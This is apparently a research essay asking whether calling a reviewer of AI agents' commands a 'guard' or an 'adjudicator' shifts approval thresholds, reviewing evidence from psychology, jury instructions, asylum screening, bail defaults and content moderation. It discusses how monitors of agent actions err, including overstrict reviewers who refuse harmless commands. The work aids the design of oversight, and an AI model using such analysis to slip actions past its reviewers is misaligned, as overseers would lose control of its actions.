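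The wording of the question alone might also matter. In *Choosing versus Rejecting*, Shafir (1993) described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every respect, and the other had striking strengths, such as a very close relationship with the child, and striking weaknesses, such as frequent travel for work. The second parent was chosen by 64% of people when the question was who should get custody, and by 55% when it was who should be denied custody. If the question made no difference, those two figures would add up to 100%. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons to choose an option when they are choosing and for reasons to reject one when they are rejecting.

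If this applies to AI agents, reviewers asked "Should I approve this?" would focus on different features of a request than reviewers asked "Should I block this?", and requests with both strong benefits and strong risks would be the most affected. The evidence for this idea is poor. Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments at dozens of sites, tested the custody problem on thousands of people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir's participants also compared two options, while a reviewer usually has only one action to accept or refuse.

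### Does telling people to be fair help?

An adjudicator framing is mostly an instruction to be fair, and that instruction has had little effect in several experiments that added it to a partisan role. In one by Simon, Stenstrom and Read, which Engel and Glöckner describe, people investigated a cheating accusation against a student on behalf of either the university or the student. All were told to be fair and objective, but the two groups' verdicts still differed by about 17 percentage points.

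Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether a reminder to be neutral would reduce the bias created by an assigned role. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case as counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or a Supreme Court justice, then predicted who would win. About 50% of the government's counsel predicted a win for the government, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendant's counsel. At the start of the survey, some students read that an advocate's role was over and that the instructor now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. Only 51 of the advocates saw the reminder, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

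*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for judging evidence. People with firm views on the death penalty read studies that supported and contradicted those views. Some were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, as a judge or juror would be. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The second instruction removed most of the usual tendency to find fault only with unwelcome studies, while the first made little difference. A second experiment, on the questions people choose when testing a hunch about someone's personality, had a similar result.

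Warning people about bias probably fails because those who read unwelcome evidence harshly already think they are being fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that telling negotiators about self-serving bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Among 49 pairs of business students negotiating over a motorcycle accident, the share that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700.

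Later attempts have been less successful. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare three explanations of the allegation in a matrix, marking which evidence was inconsistent with each, but this did not significantly reduce allegiance. They also review earlier experiments in which Sauerland and colleagues gave mock experts alternative scenarios, or told them to consider evidence on both sides, and neither reduced the bias. Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters from fictitious lawyers and did not produce the bias at all. Considering the opposite may work best when people have to produce the contrary arguments themselves, as Babcock's negotiators did, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

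The results imply that calling a reviewer fair-minded may change very little. A specific question, such as "What would have to be true for this deletion to harm someone?", is more likely to improve the decision, and either an adjudicator or a guard could ask it.

### Having to justify the decision

In Engel and Glöckner's experiments, paying people for accuracy did not remove role-induced bias, even at €100. Requiring people to justify their opinions can work better, depending on when they learn of the requirement and who the audience is. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more self-critically when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed its own views. People who know what the audience wants tend to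 adopt its position, and those who learn that they must justify an opinion only after committing to it spend their effort defending it.

In 1983, Tetlock used a murder case to show that it matters when people learn they will have to justify their verdict. People who read the incriminating evidence first were more likely to think the defendant guilty than people who read it last. The order made no difference to people who were told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but it still affected those who were told afterward.

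Reviewers of agents' actions rarely have an audience that encourages careful judgement. Denials are easiest to justify to a manager who asks only about breaches, while approvals are easiest to justify to an impatient user. In both cases, accountability would move the reviewer's threshold towards what the audience wants, and researchers might attribute strictness to a guard framing when it came from fear of blame. Reviewers would probably take more care if they had to justify a sample of both their approvals and denials to someone who judged the reasoning and did not yet know the outcome.

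### How far does a guard resemble a prosecutor?

Simon and colleagues found that people given a side began to wish for it to win, and that those who wished for it more strongly distorted the evidence more. An overseer told to act as a guard may lack that motive, unless the prompt or the employer treats every blocked action as a success. Unlike a prosecutor, who wants a conviction, a guard has no reason to want a denial, because letting in a hundred people with valid passes is doing the job well.

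Partisan experiments also compare two opposite roles, whereas an adjudicator and a guard are more like a neutral party and one side. The few studies with a neutral group suggest that it differs less from either side than the two sides differ from each other. In Spamann's study, the two sets of advocates differed by 30 points, and the justices were 10 points from one set and 20 from the other. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, the people working for the court did not differ significantly from either side in the evidence they stressed.

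Most participants had also made a case for their side before judging. Engel and Glöckner's interns drafted a pleading, and Spamann's students argued aloud. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests that the arguments people make in one role come to mind more easily afterwards and influence later judgements. A reviewer who has only read a one-line description of the job hasn't made any such arguments, so the description may have a weaker effect.

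When two groups predict the same court's decision and systematically disagree, at least one must be wrong, as Spamann points out. But an adjudicator and a guard can disagree about the branch deletion without either being wrong about the facts, if they weigh the two errors differently. Courtroom experiments are therefore best at detecting distorted readings but poor at detecting a reasonable change of threshold. None of them presented enough cases with known answers to calculate d′ and c for each role.

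Two findings seem likely to carry over anyway. The first is that roles had more influence when the judgement left more room for interpretation. They affected scores on the PCL-R more than on the Static-99R, and judgements of a fairly sound police interview more than those of an obviously bad one. So a role should matter more for a vague request to tidy up branches than for a request covered by a specific rule. The second is that, in Engel and Glöckner's experiments, the bias appeared among the students who made their predictions quickly but not among the slower half. Taking longer may have corrected the bias, or unbiased people may have taken longer because they found the case harder. If taking longer did correct the bias, someone who approves commands in a few seconds has little protection from the influence of whatever role the developer has suggested.

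The closest parallel in this research to a guard's default is a German legal standard that requires experts to rule out every alternative explanation before they call an allegation credible. All of Otzipka and Volbert's participants worked under that rule, and their average ratings were low whichever side had hired them, between 19 and 32 out of 100. Otzipka and Volbert suggest that a shared habit of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour may have hidden differences between the sides. The rule's effect is uncertain, however, because the case file was ambiguous and no group worked without the rule. A reviewer explicitly told to deny when in doubt might likewise give much the same answers whether assigned the role of adjudicator or guard.

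## Do jurors, asylum screeners and parole boards decide differently under different instructions?

Unlike Otzipka and Volbert, Cicchini and White varied the rule for resolving doubt while keeping the case the same in *Truth or Doubt?* (2016). They recruited 298 American adults online to act as jurors in a fictional criminal trial and randomly gave each juror one of three instructions on the burden of proof, which is the rule for which side has to prove its case and how convincingly.

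### Searching for doubt or for truth

In the trial, a fifteen-year-old accused the defendant of sexual touching, and the defendant denied it. No eyewitness or physical evidence supported the accusation. The jurors read a summary of the testimony and both lawyers' closing arguments, then read their instruction and gave a verdict.

One group read a standard 269-word instruction that required proof of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and ended by telling jurors to give the defendant the benefit of every such doubt. In that group, 16 of 100 people convicted. Another group read the same instruction with fourteen words added at the end, telling them "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth", and 29 of 100 convicted. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

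The remaining jurors read that the defendant was presumed innocent and that the state had to prove its case, but nothing about reasonable doubt. Their instruction ended with the same command to search for truth and not for doubt, and 29 of 98 convicted. The fourteen words therefore seem to have removed almost all of the reasonable-doubt standard's effect on the jurors who had just read it.

Many American courts have used similar wording. Cicchini and White cite appeals from thirteen jurisdictions in which defendants challenged it, and the appeals courts upheld every conviction. The judges usually reasoned that jurors would follow the part about reasonable doubt and disregard the rest.

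A follow-up by Cicchini and White, *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, used 248 new jurors, a shorter instruction and a different case, with an adult accuser and a less credible defendant. Of the jurors given only the reasonable-doubt instruction, 22.6% voted to convict, compared with 33.1% of those whose instruction added the same closing words. The article reports a one-sided significance test, which makes the result look stronger than it is. On the usual two-sided test, chance would produce a gap this large nearly 7% of the time. But when the two experiments are pooled, the conviction rates are 20% and 31%, a gap that chance would produce only about 0.5% of the time.

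The follow-up also asked jurors, after their verdict, what they thought the instruction meant. Among those who had read only about reasonable doubt, 15% believed they could convict despite having one, compared with 28% of those who had also read the extra words. Jurors who believed this convicted 54% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Cicchini and White conclude that the misunderstanding explains the effect, but it can explain only part of it. If the belief raises the conviction rate by 33 points, a rise of 13 percentage points in the share of jurors who hold it should increase convictions by about 4 points, and they rose by more than 10. Some jurors may also have convicted first and then interpreted the instruction to justify their verdict.

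Bauer (2017), in *A Criticism of the Cicchini and White Studies*, accepts the results but thinks the words "not to search for doubt" are probably responsible, and that "search for the truth" may be harmless. The objection is good because every juror who read one phrase also read the other. Telling jurors to find the truth changes the question they answer, while telling them not to look for doubt comes close to reversing the default. Asking a reviewer of AI actions to judge each request fairly resembles the first instruction, and nobody tells such a reviewer to stop looking for danger. If Bauer is right, an ordinary adjudicator framing might have much less effect than the fourteen words did.

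There are other reasons for caution. The jurors decided without deliberating, and in the first experiment only about 65% could later identify the instruction they had read. Cicchini is also a defence lawyer who campaigns to have the wording removed, and in *The Battle over the Burden of Proof* (2017) he tries to refute twenty arguments that prosecutors have used to keep it. Random assignment protects the results from most of the ways his interest could bias them, but a replication by someone else would be useful.

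### Who is making the request?

A criminal trial resembles the approval of an agent's action if we treat the prosecution as the party asking for permission. The state asks to punish someone, and a juror approves the request by convicting or denies it by acquitting. The boundary protects the accused. The reasonable-doubt instruction is then a guard's instruction, because jurors must refuse the request unless the state has shown that it should succeed. The instruction to search for the truth is closer to an adjudicator's. On this reading, jurors given the more neutral instruction approved the request more often, as a developer would expect of an adjudicator.

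How the guard role maps onto a juror's verdict depends on what the guard protects. A juror who saw the job as protecting the public from offenders would also be a guard, and would presumably convict more.

The effect was moderate. If jurors' impressions of guilt follow a bell curve, the extra words moved the threshold for conviction by about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. By comparison, the thresholds of the hypothetical adjudicator and guard, whose refusals differed so much over 10,000 requests, were one standard deviation apart. A juror's sex mattered about as much as the instruction did, with women convicting more often than men by 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

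We can't tell from either experiment whether one instruction made jurors more accurate than another, because each used a single invented case with no true answer to compare the verdicts with. The jurors' confidence doesn't help either, since each group rated its certainty at about 7 out of 10, whatever instruction it had read.

The jurors' task also differed from reviewing an agent's commands. In the first experiment, they spent nearly fourteen minutes on average on one case, while a reviewer may have a few seconds for each command. An acquittal would have ended the case, but an agent can make a narrower request after a refusal.

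### Border agents as asylum screeners

In 2019 the US government assigned Border Patrol agents to conduct asylum screening interviews, which asylum officers had always conducted. Migrants who face rapid deportation and say they are afraid to go home are entitled to one of these interviews. The interviewer decides whether there is a "significant possibility" that the person could establish eligibility for asylum, which itself requires only about a 10% chance of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion. Those who pass get a full hearing before an immigration judge rather than asylum itself.

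That June, Border Patrol agents, who arrest people crossing between official entry points, began conducting some of these interviews under the same legal test. About 60 agents completed nearly 2,000 screenings and passed 47% of applicants, while asylum officers usually passed more than 80%, according to BuzzFeed News' *Under Trump’s New Project, Border Patrol Agents Have Approved Fewer Than Half*. One asylum officer told BuzzFeed News that the agents saw their job as catching "the liar and the fraudsters", whereas asylum officers learn that "when there is doubt, you default with the applicant".

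This resembles the comparison between guard and adjudicator roles that nobody has run on agents' actions, but the government did not assign applicants to the two groups at random, and several other things also differed or changed.

Most importantly, the law changed. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen USCIS's Oversight and Data Quality* (2020), the congressional watchdog's audit of the screenings, describes a rule that took effect in July 2019. With narrow exceptions, it made people ineligible for asylum if they had reached the southern border through another country. A court suspended the rule within days, but it applied nationwide again from September. So the agents did much of their screening under stricter law than the asylum officers had in earlier years.

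A fairer comparison uses the same months for both groups. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy group that opposed the practice, reports that Border Patrol agents had passed 35% of applicants since August 2019, while asylum officers had passed 57%. That gap is 22 points instead of more than 33, because the asylum officers' rate had also fallen. Human Rights First (2022), another advocacy group, reports that the border officers' rate was 20 percent lower than the asylum officers', but doesn't make clear whether it means percentage points.

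An early count, though small, suggests a gap similar to the later one. By August, agents had completed only about 200 screenings, many of them presumably before the new rule had much effect, and had passed 54%. According to GAO, asylum officers in earlier years passed between 73% and 80% of completed cases, a total that includes cases closed without a decision. Their pass rate was therefore 19 to 26 points higher.

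The agents and asylum officers may still have interviewed different kinds of applicants. In September 2019 the agents began work at a detention centre for families in Dilley, Texas, while asylum officers interviewed all kinds of applicants across the country. The families probably did not have weaker claims. Between 2014 and mid-2019, immigration judges overturned 54% of the denials they reviewed from family centres, compared with 22% overall, so officers had if anything been too strict with families. Nationality could also matter, since the dangers people flee vary greatly by country, but neither BuzzFeed News nor the American Immigration Council breaks the rates down that way.

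The agents had two to five weeks of training, while asylum officers had at least nine, plus three or four more in the busiest offices. An experienced asylum officer had to approve every decision before it became final, which should have narrowed the gap between the two groups' decisions. If supervisors corrected the worst denials, the agents' first decisions were even further from those of asylum officers than the published rates suggest.

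The agents may also have known what the government wanted. An opinion piece published by LexisNexis (2019) cites an NBC report that Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, had argued for using border agents because they would be tougher and pass fewer people. An agent who denied an applicant to please the administration would be responding to an incentive that could affect someone with any job title.

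The comparison has a more basic problem as a test of role framing, which is that the agents differed from other interviewers in their previous work rather than in their instructions. The government's agreement of January 2020 required the agents to conduct "non-adversarial" interviews, which is an instruction for an adjudicator rather than a guard, and the regulations already required the same of everyone who did the job. In *A.B.-B. v. Morgan* (2020), the ruling that blocked the practice, the written requirement did little to reassure the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge wrote that the agents would need at least as much training as asylum officers "to overcome their adversarial instincts and act as neutral decision-makers".

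The case is fair evidence that people with a guard's background approve requests at a rate roughly 20 points lower, even when their instructions call for neutrality. It gives little support to the idea that describing the job differently to the same people would have that effect. If anything, it suggests that an instruction to be neutral does little to offset the influence of years of other work, so it may matter whether a company recruits its reviewers from its security team or from the people who use its agents.

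The asylum officers also leaned one way, because they were trained to resolve doubt in the applicant's favour. The two groups therefore probably differed in their default as well as in their outlook. That default makes sense for a screening interview, since a judge will examine the claim of anyone who passes, while a mistaken refusal can send someone back to be killed. With an agent's command, a mistaken approval usually does more harm than a mistaken refusal.

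### Did the agents judge worse?

The court record suggests that the agents sometimes collected fewer facts, so the lower pass rate may not be due only to a stricter standard of proof. One of the four mothers who brought the case had reported sexual abuse, and the agent asked no follow-up questions. Another agent did not ask about the investigation into the murder of an applicant's husband. These are the accounts of applicants who had lost, so they cannot show how common such failures were. But an interviewer looking for lies will probably ask different questions from one looking for a valid claim.

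The right to a second review did not solve this, since immigration judges had upheld all four denials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out that a fresh review of the written record does little good if the interviewer left out the important facts. The same could happen when a reviewer denies an AI agent's action and a second reviewer sees only the first reviewer's summary.

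Nobody can calculate d′ for the two groups, because the government deports the people they turned away without finding out which of them faced persecution. Later outcomes for those who passed don't help much. According to GAO, by March 2019 judges had granted asylum in about a quarter of the completed cases that began with a successful screening and included an asylum application. The other three quarters were not all screening errors, because screeners decide only whether a claim might succeed.

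### A presumption of release

In June 2011, Kentucky kept the same judges but changed their default for setting bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first put up money, known as bail. The judges already had access to a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A new law required them to consider it and recommended that they ask for no money when the score was low or moderate.

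In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which cites a study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared. A growing number of judges used their discretion to depart from the recommendation. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

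*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases, found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, presumably because many of those spared bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial both rose. Reformers had hoped that better predictions would help judges tell risky defendants from safe ones, and so release more people without more harm. The results look more like judges lowered their threshold for release and made more mistakes as a result.

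Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also examined Virginia, where recommendations based on risk scores again did little to change how many people were locked up. Individual judges varied widely in how often they followed the advice, so a default that reviewers may override will affect some of them far more than others.

The Kentucky law both required judges to look at the score and recommended what to do about it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two effects using cases from 2011 to 2013. The recommendation applied to defendants with low and moderate scores from June 2011 but not to those with high scores, so Albright compared how decisions changed in each group. She also compared defendants whose scores were just above or below the cut-off. Lenient decisions became about 50% more common for low and moderate scores. Albright estimates that judges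 had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

The effect is clearest for defendants about whom the score gave judges no new information. Some faced only minor charges and had no convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors, so any judge could see that they were low risk. Lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, because the judges had learned what the state now expected as the normal decision.

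This is the best evidence in any of these settings that a default can change decisions while the facts stay the same. It does not contradict Stevenson's finding that the effect faded, because Albright's data stop in 2013.

Albright describes two studies with similar findings. Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined criminal sentences for which someone had miscalculated the recommended range, and found that sentences still moved towards that range, whether it was too high or too low. Hausman found that US immigration authorities released about half as many detainees after they stopped a computer from recommending release. But they changed the computer's risk predictions at the same time, which may have contributed to the drop.

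Some states have presumptive parole, under which a parole board must release an eligible prisoner early unless it can give a strong reason to refuse. Previously, the prisoner had to persuade the board. Michigan passed a law of this kind in 2018 for prisoners who score well on its parole guidelines. Kentucky's experience suggests that results from the fifth year of such a law are a better basis for judging it than results from the first.

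### Mistakes that nobody sees

One likely reason judges drift back towards strictness is that only one of their two kinds of error is visible. If a parole board releases a man who then commits a murder, the newspapers will report it and may name the people who released him. If the board keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended, nobody finds out, because he was never released.

Suppose a board considers 100 prisoners, 20 of whom would commit a serious crime if released. It releases 50 of them, and 5 reoffend. Of the 50 it keeps in prison, 15 would have reoffended and 35 would not. The board will hear about its 5 false approvals, perhaps for years, and about none of its 35 false refusals. If it becomes stricter after each scandal, no news of false refusals will prompt it to relax again. It may end up far stricter than it would choose to be if it could see both kinds of error, while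 believing that its record is improving.

Albright thinks the Kentucky recommendations worked partly by reducing judges' exposure to blame. A judge who releases someone despite the risk takes all the blame if it goes wrong, but a judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation, since decisions changed even where the recommendation conveyed no information about risk. They also fit a simpler explanation, that judges followed the recommendation because the legislature had told them what it wanted, without thinking about blame.

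In the best-known study of how parole decisions shift towards refusal, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli judges granted about 65% of requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. Their suggested explanation was fatigue rather than blame, with tired judges falling back on the easier decision to refuse. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. They also argued that judges may put off a long case when a break is near.

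A security officer who reviews other people's agents may, like a parole board, hear mostly about wrongful approvals. A parole board can't release a prisoner just to test whether a denial was right, but engineers can often run a denied command on a copy of the system to see whether it would have done any harm.

### What a burden of proof adds to a job title

A legal burden of proof sets who has to prove what, how sure the decision-maker must be, and who wins if the evidence falls short. The level of certainty required also implies how bad one kind of wrong decision is compared with the other. In an ordinary civil case the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, which makes sense if both errors are equally bad. Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, but a juror who convicts only when at least 90% sure treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful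 acquittal. The asylum standard is close to the reverse, since granting protection at a 10% chance of persecution implies that wrongly sending someone back is nine times as bad as wrongly letting them stay.

Calling an overseer a "guard" or an "adjudicator" does not specify how sure they must be that a command is safe before approving it. Two guards could agree completely about their role and still differ over whether to require 80% or 99% certainty.

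The asylum figures suggest how much the law can affect decisions even when the screener's title stays the same. Asylum officers passed at least 73% of applicants in the years before the 2019 rule and 57% in the months after it, though their duty to conduct neutral interviews had not changed. That drop of at least 16 points is similar in size to the 22-point gap between asylum officers and Border Patrol agents, who differed in career and training as well as outlook. The comparison is rough because the rule was not the only change in those months, and the two rates may not count closed cases in the same way.

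Something similar happened in 2023 under a different president, when a new rule presumed that certain migrants were ineligible for asylum unless they could show otherwise. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is rejecting asylum seekers at much higher rates* (2023) reported the resulting rise in rejections. The rule shifted the burden of proof onto the applicant but did not change the interviewers' role.

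None of these studies directly compared the effect of a title with that of a burden of proof, so the case for ranking the burden higher rests on comparisons across very different settings. Still, there is much less evidence that the title affects decisions. The only people in these studies with a guard's title also had careers as guards, and their written instructions told them to be neutral.

Stated defaults can also lose their effect. Fourteen words at the end of a jury instruction undid most of one default, and Kentucky's judges gradually stopped following another. If a developer writes "deny unless the user asked for this deletion" but ends the prompt with "use your judgement and keep the work moving", the reviewer may follow only the last line.

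## Does the question put to content moderators change what they remove?

Content moderators decide which posts a website should take down. Like people reviewing an agent's actions, they see mostly harmless items and a few harmful ones. Removing a post corresponds to denying a request, so leaving a harmful post up is a false approval and removing a harmless one is a false refusal. The stakes are usually lower in moderation, because a moderator can restore a post removed by mistake, while a deleted branch may be impossible to restore. But researchers can show many people the same post and change only the question, which is hard to do with asylum claims.

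### Reporting the facts or judging the violation

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of finding out whether an item breaks a rule. One is to ask people which features the item has and then apply the rule to their answers. The other is to show people the rule and ask whether the item breaks it. If the rule depends only on those features, both methods should give the same result.

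The researchers wrote four rules, each banning anything with at least one of three features. A dress code banned clothes that showed a lot of skin, clothes with text or pictures, and short shorts or skirts. A school banned meals that were high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or lacked fruit and vegetables. An apartment building banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A discussion forum banned comments that were obscene, threatening or negative about characteristics such as race or religion. Each rule had its own set of 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people answered each version of the question for every item. In all, 3,373 online workers took part.

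Those who reported features never saw the rule. If they reported any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation. The others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons by marking which features were present.

For all four rules, people's answers amounted to "violation" more often when they reported features than when they judged whether the rule was violated. On average, the share of people giving such answers was higher by less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

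The gap was usually wider for items that people found hard to classify. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals where at least a fifth of the people reporting features disagreed with the rest. For comments, the closest of the four to real moderation, they differed significantly on only 3.5% of items, which is no more than chance could produce at the usual 5% threshold. But with 20 people in each group, only a large difference on a single comment would have been detectable. The groups' answers about comments differed slightly on average, but the results don't identify particular comments that they judged differently.

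People who know the rule also know what the question is for, and this may affect how they interpret a feature such as "shows a lot of skin", which can mean something different in an office than at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told another group the setting but not the rule, and asked them to report features. Their answers still differed significantly from those of people who judged violations. On a subset of the items, the researchers also found no significant difference between asking whether an item broke the rule and asking whether it complied, or between asking for the verdict before the features and after them. The first result is a further reason to doubt that "Should I approve this?" and "Should I block this?" lead to different decisions.

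The difference carried over to AI models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then measured accuracy as agreement with people who had seen the rule and judged violations directly. Classifiers trained on reported features were less accurate and more likely to call a permitted item a violation. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20–40% of the training labels were corrupted. Because the test treated the direct judgments as correct, it can't show which group of people was right. But a company that trained an AI reviewer on actions labelled "destructive" or "affects shared files" might find that it denied more actions than the company's own staff would.

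### Why the direct question produced fewer violations

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they decide whether someone broke a rule, because a wrong verdict may hurt somebody, while a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. On this account, people see the same amount of skin or sugar whichever question they are asked, but need more of it before they call it a violation, which is a higher c with no change in d′.

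The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and it only partly fits their results. The gap was widest for meals and dogs, but if people were sparing the person they judged, it should have been widest for clothes somebody was wearing and comments somebody had written.

Part of the gap could arise because three questions give three chances for a mistaken "yes". Someone who wrongly reports each feature 10% of the time, independently, will cause 27% of harmless items to be counted as violations, compared with 10% for someone with the same error rate on a single question. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, although some of them may have left a feature unmarked to match their verdict.

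The researchers also filled the groups in batches from the same pool of workers instead of assigning each person at random. The gap remained after they adjusted for the workers' age and gender, where known, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Suppose a developer forbids an agent to delete anything on a shared server unless the user named it. The developer could ask a reviewer whether a command deletes something on the server and whether the user named it, then have software apply the rule. Or the developer could show the reviewer the rule and ask whether the command breaks it. The experiment suggests that the reviewer would approve more commands when asked whether they break the rule, mainly in doubtful cases, such as when the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and so arguably did name what to delete.

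The experiment compared two questions. Nobody in it had the role of guard or adjudicator, and in practice both would probably know the rule, so the result can't be used to predict how far their decisions would differ. It does suggest that a developer could make decisions stricter without telling anyone to be strict.

### Personal opinion or written criteria

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested instructions that come closer to describing a role. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group had to give their own opinions and disregard what other people might think. Another had to set aside their feelings and decide whether each post met the criteria in a detailed set of guidelines. The third also had to decide whether each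 post met the criteria for hate speech, but had only a one-sentence definition.

People with the detailed guidelines agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 74% for those giving opinions and 72.5% for those with the short definition. Their scores on Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), were 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively. People asked to apply criteria that weren't spelled out disagreed about as much as people giving their opinions. The detailed guidelines probably caused the higher agreement, although the group that had them was also the only one told to set feelings aside.

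People who agree more about which posts are hateful don't necessarily remove more of them. Röttger and colleagues don't report how many posts each group called hateful, but their agreement figures allow a rough estimate. κ corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how often people use each label, so comparing κ with the percentage agreement shows how uneven the split between labels was. If the percentages are averages over pairs of people, the less common label made up about 20% of answers in the opinion group, 20% with the short definition and 17% with the full guidelines. The calculation can't show which label that was, but unless it differed between groups, the guidelines made people far more consistent without making them much stricter or more lenient.

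A reviewer told to "apply the policy, not your own view" may therefore go on applying their own view wherever the policy is vague.

The layout of the screen can also change the answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, gave 917 people the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and randomly assigned them to one of five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. People marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both labels were boxes on one screen, and 33.5% when they checked all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language. This difference of nearly 7 points is close to the largest difference consistent with Balagopalan and colleagues' result for comments. Giving only the guards a checklist of dangers could therefore distort a test of framing, just as giving them a better display would.

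### Agreeing about the harm but not the removal

Moderators also have their own thresholds for removing content. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked people how toxic they found comments and, separately, whether a website should allow them. About 30% of participants would not have removed any comments, and a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

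Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used data shared by Kumar, covering 16,221 Americans and 102,463 comments. For the same comments, women favoured removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian participants favoured it 39% of the time, more than any other racial group. Yet women did not find the comments more toxic than men did, and Asian participants did not find them more toxic than white participants did. These groups seem to have differed in how much toxicity they would tolerate.

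The participants gave opinions and had no platform's rules to apply, so trained moderators would probably differ less from one another. But the remaining differences could still obscure the effect of a sentence about the reviewer's role, and in a small experiment, a chance imbalance between the groups could look like an effect of framing.

Chen and Lee also simulated teams with different memberships. As the share of men on a team rose from 10% to 90%, the team went from removing 22.5% of the toxicity women perceived to removing 12%. *HateBuffer* (2025) changed the appearance of hateful posts to protect moderators' mental health. Neither study varied what moderators understood their job to be.

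### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised its company-wide threshold for removing posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking a post down, and called this a trade-off that meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". The company also stopped using its filters to look for less serious violations and waited for users to report them instead.

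Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

A higher threshold could produce a drop of that size without any improvement in judgement. For example, replacing the hypothetical guard with the equally discriminating adjudicator would cut false refusals by 78%. Meta did remove less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that the company took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, while action against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million posts to 5.1 million. A company that removes half as many posts will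 make half as many mistakes if the same proportion of its removals are wrong. SMEX, a digital-rights group, similarly objected that the numbers look better partly because Meta is looking for fewer violations.

Precision, Meta's term for the proportion of removals that are correct, is more informative. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies 80–90%, so the improvement looks much smaller than a 75% cut in mistakes. However, the later figures are worldwide, and Meta may not have measured them the same way. Precision also tends to rise with the threshold, and the hypothetical adjudicator's is about three times the guard's.

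Meta's removals may also have become more accurate. The company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It made these changes at about the same time as it changed the threshold, so without a comparison group nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

Zuckerberg's prediction that Meta would catch less seems to have been right for at least one kind of content. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of more than a third, though Meta called it small. The company attributed it partly to people sharing more of this material and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta reported another increase in the second quarter, which it attributed to those efforts alone. It responded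 with measures that included new enforcement guidance. Prevalence stayed roughly the same for most other violations.

Later comparisons are harder to interpret because Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples it uses to measure prevalence. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), this is why the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. The new training increased the measurement by about half, with no sign that users were seeing more of this content.

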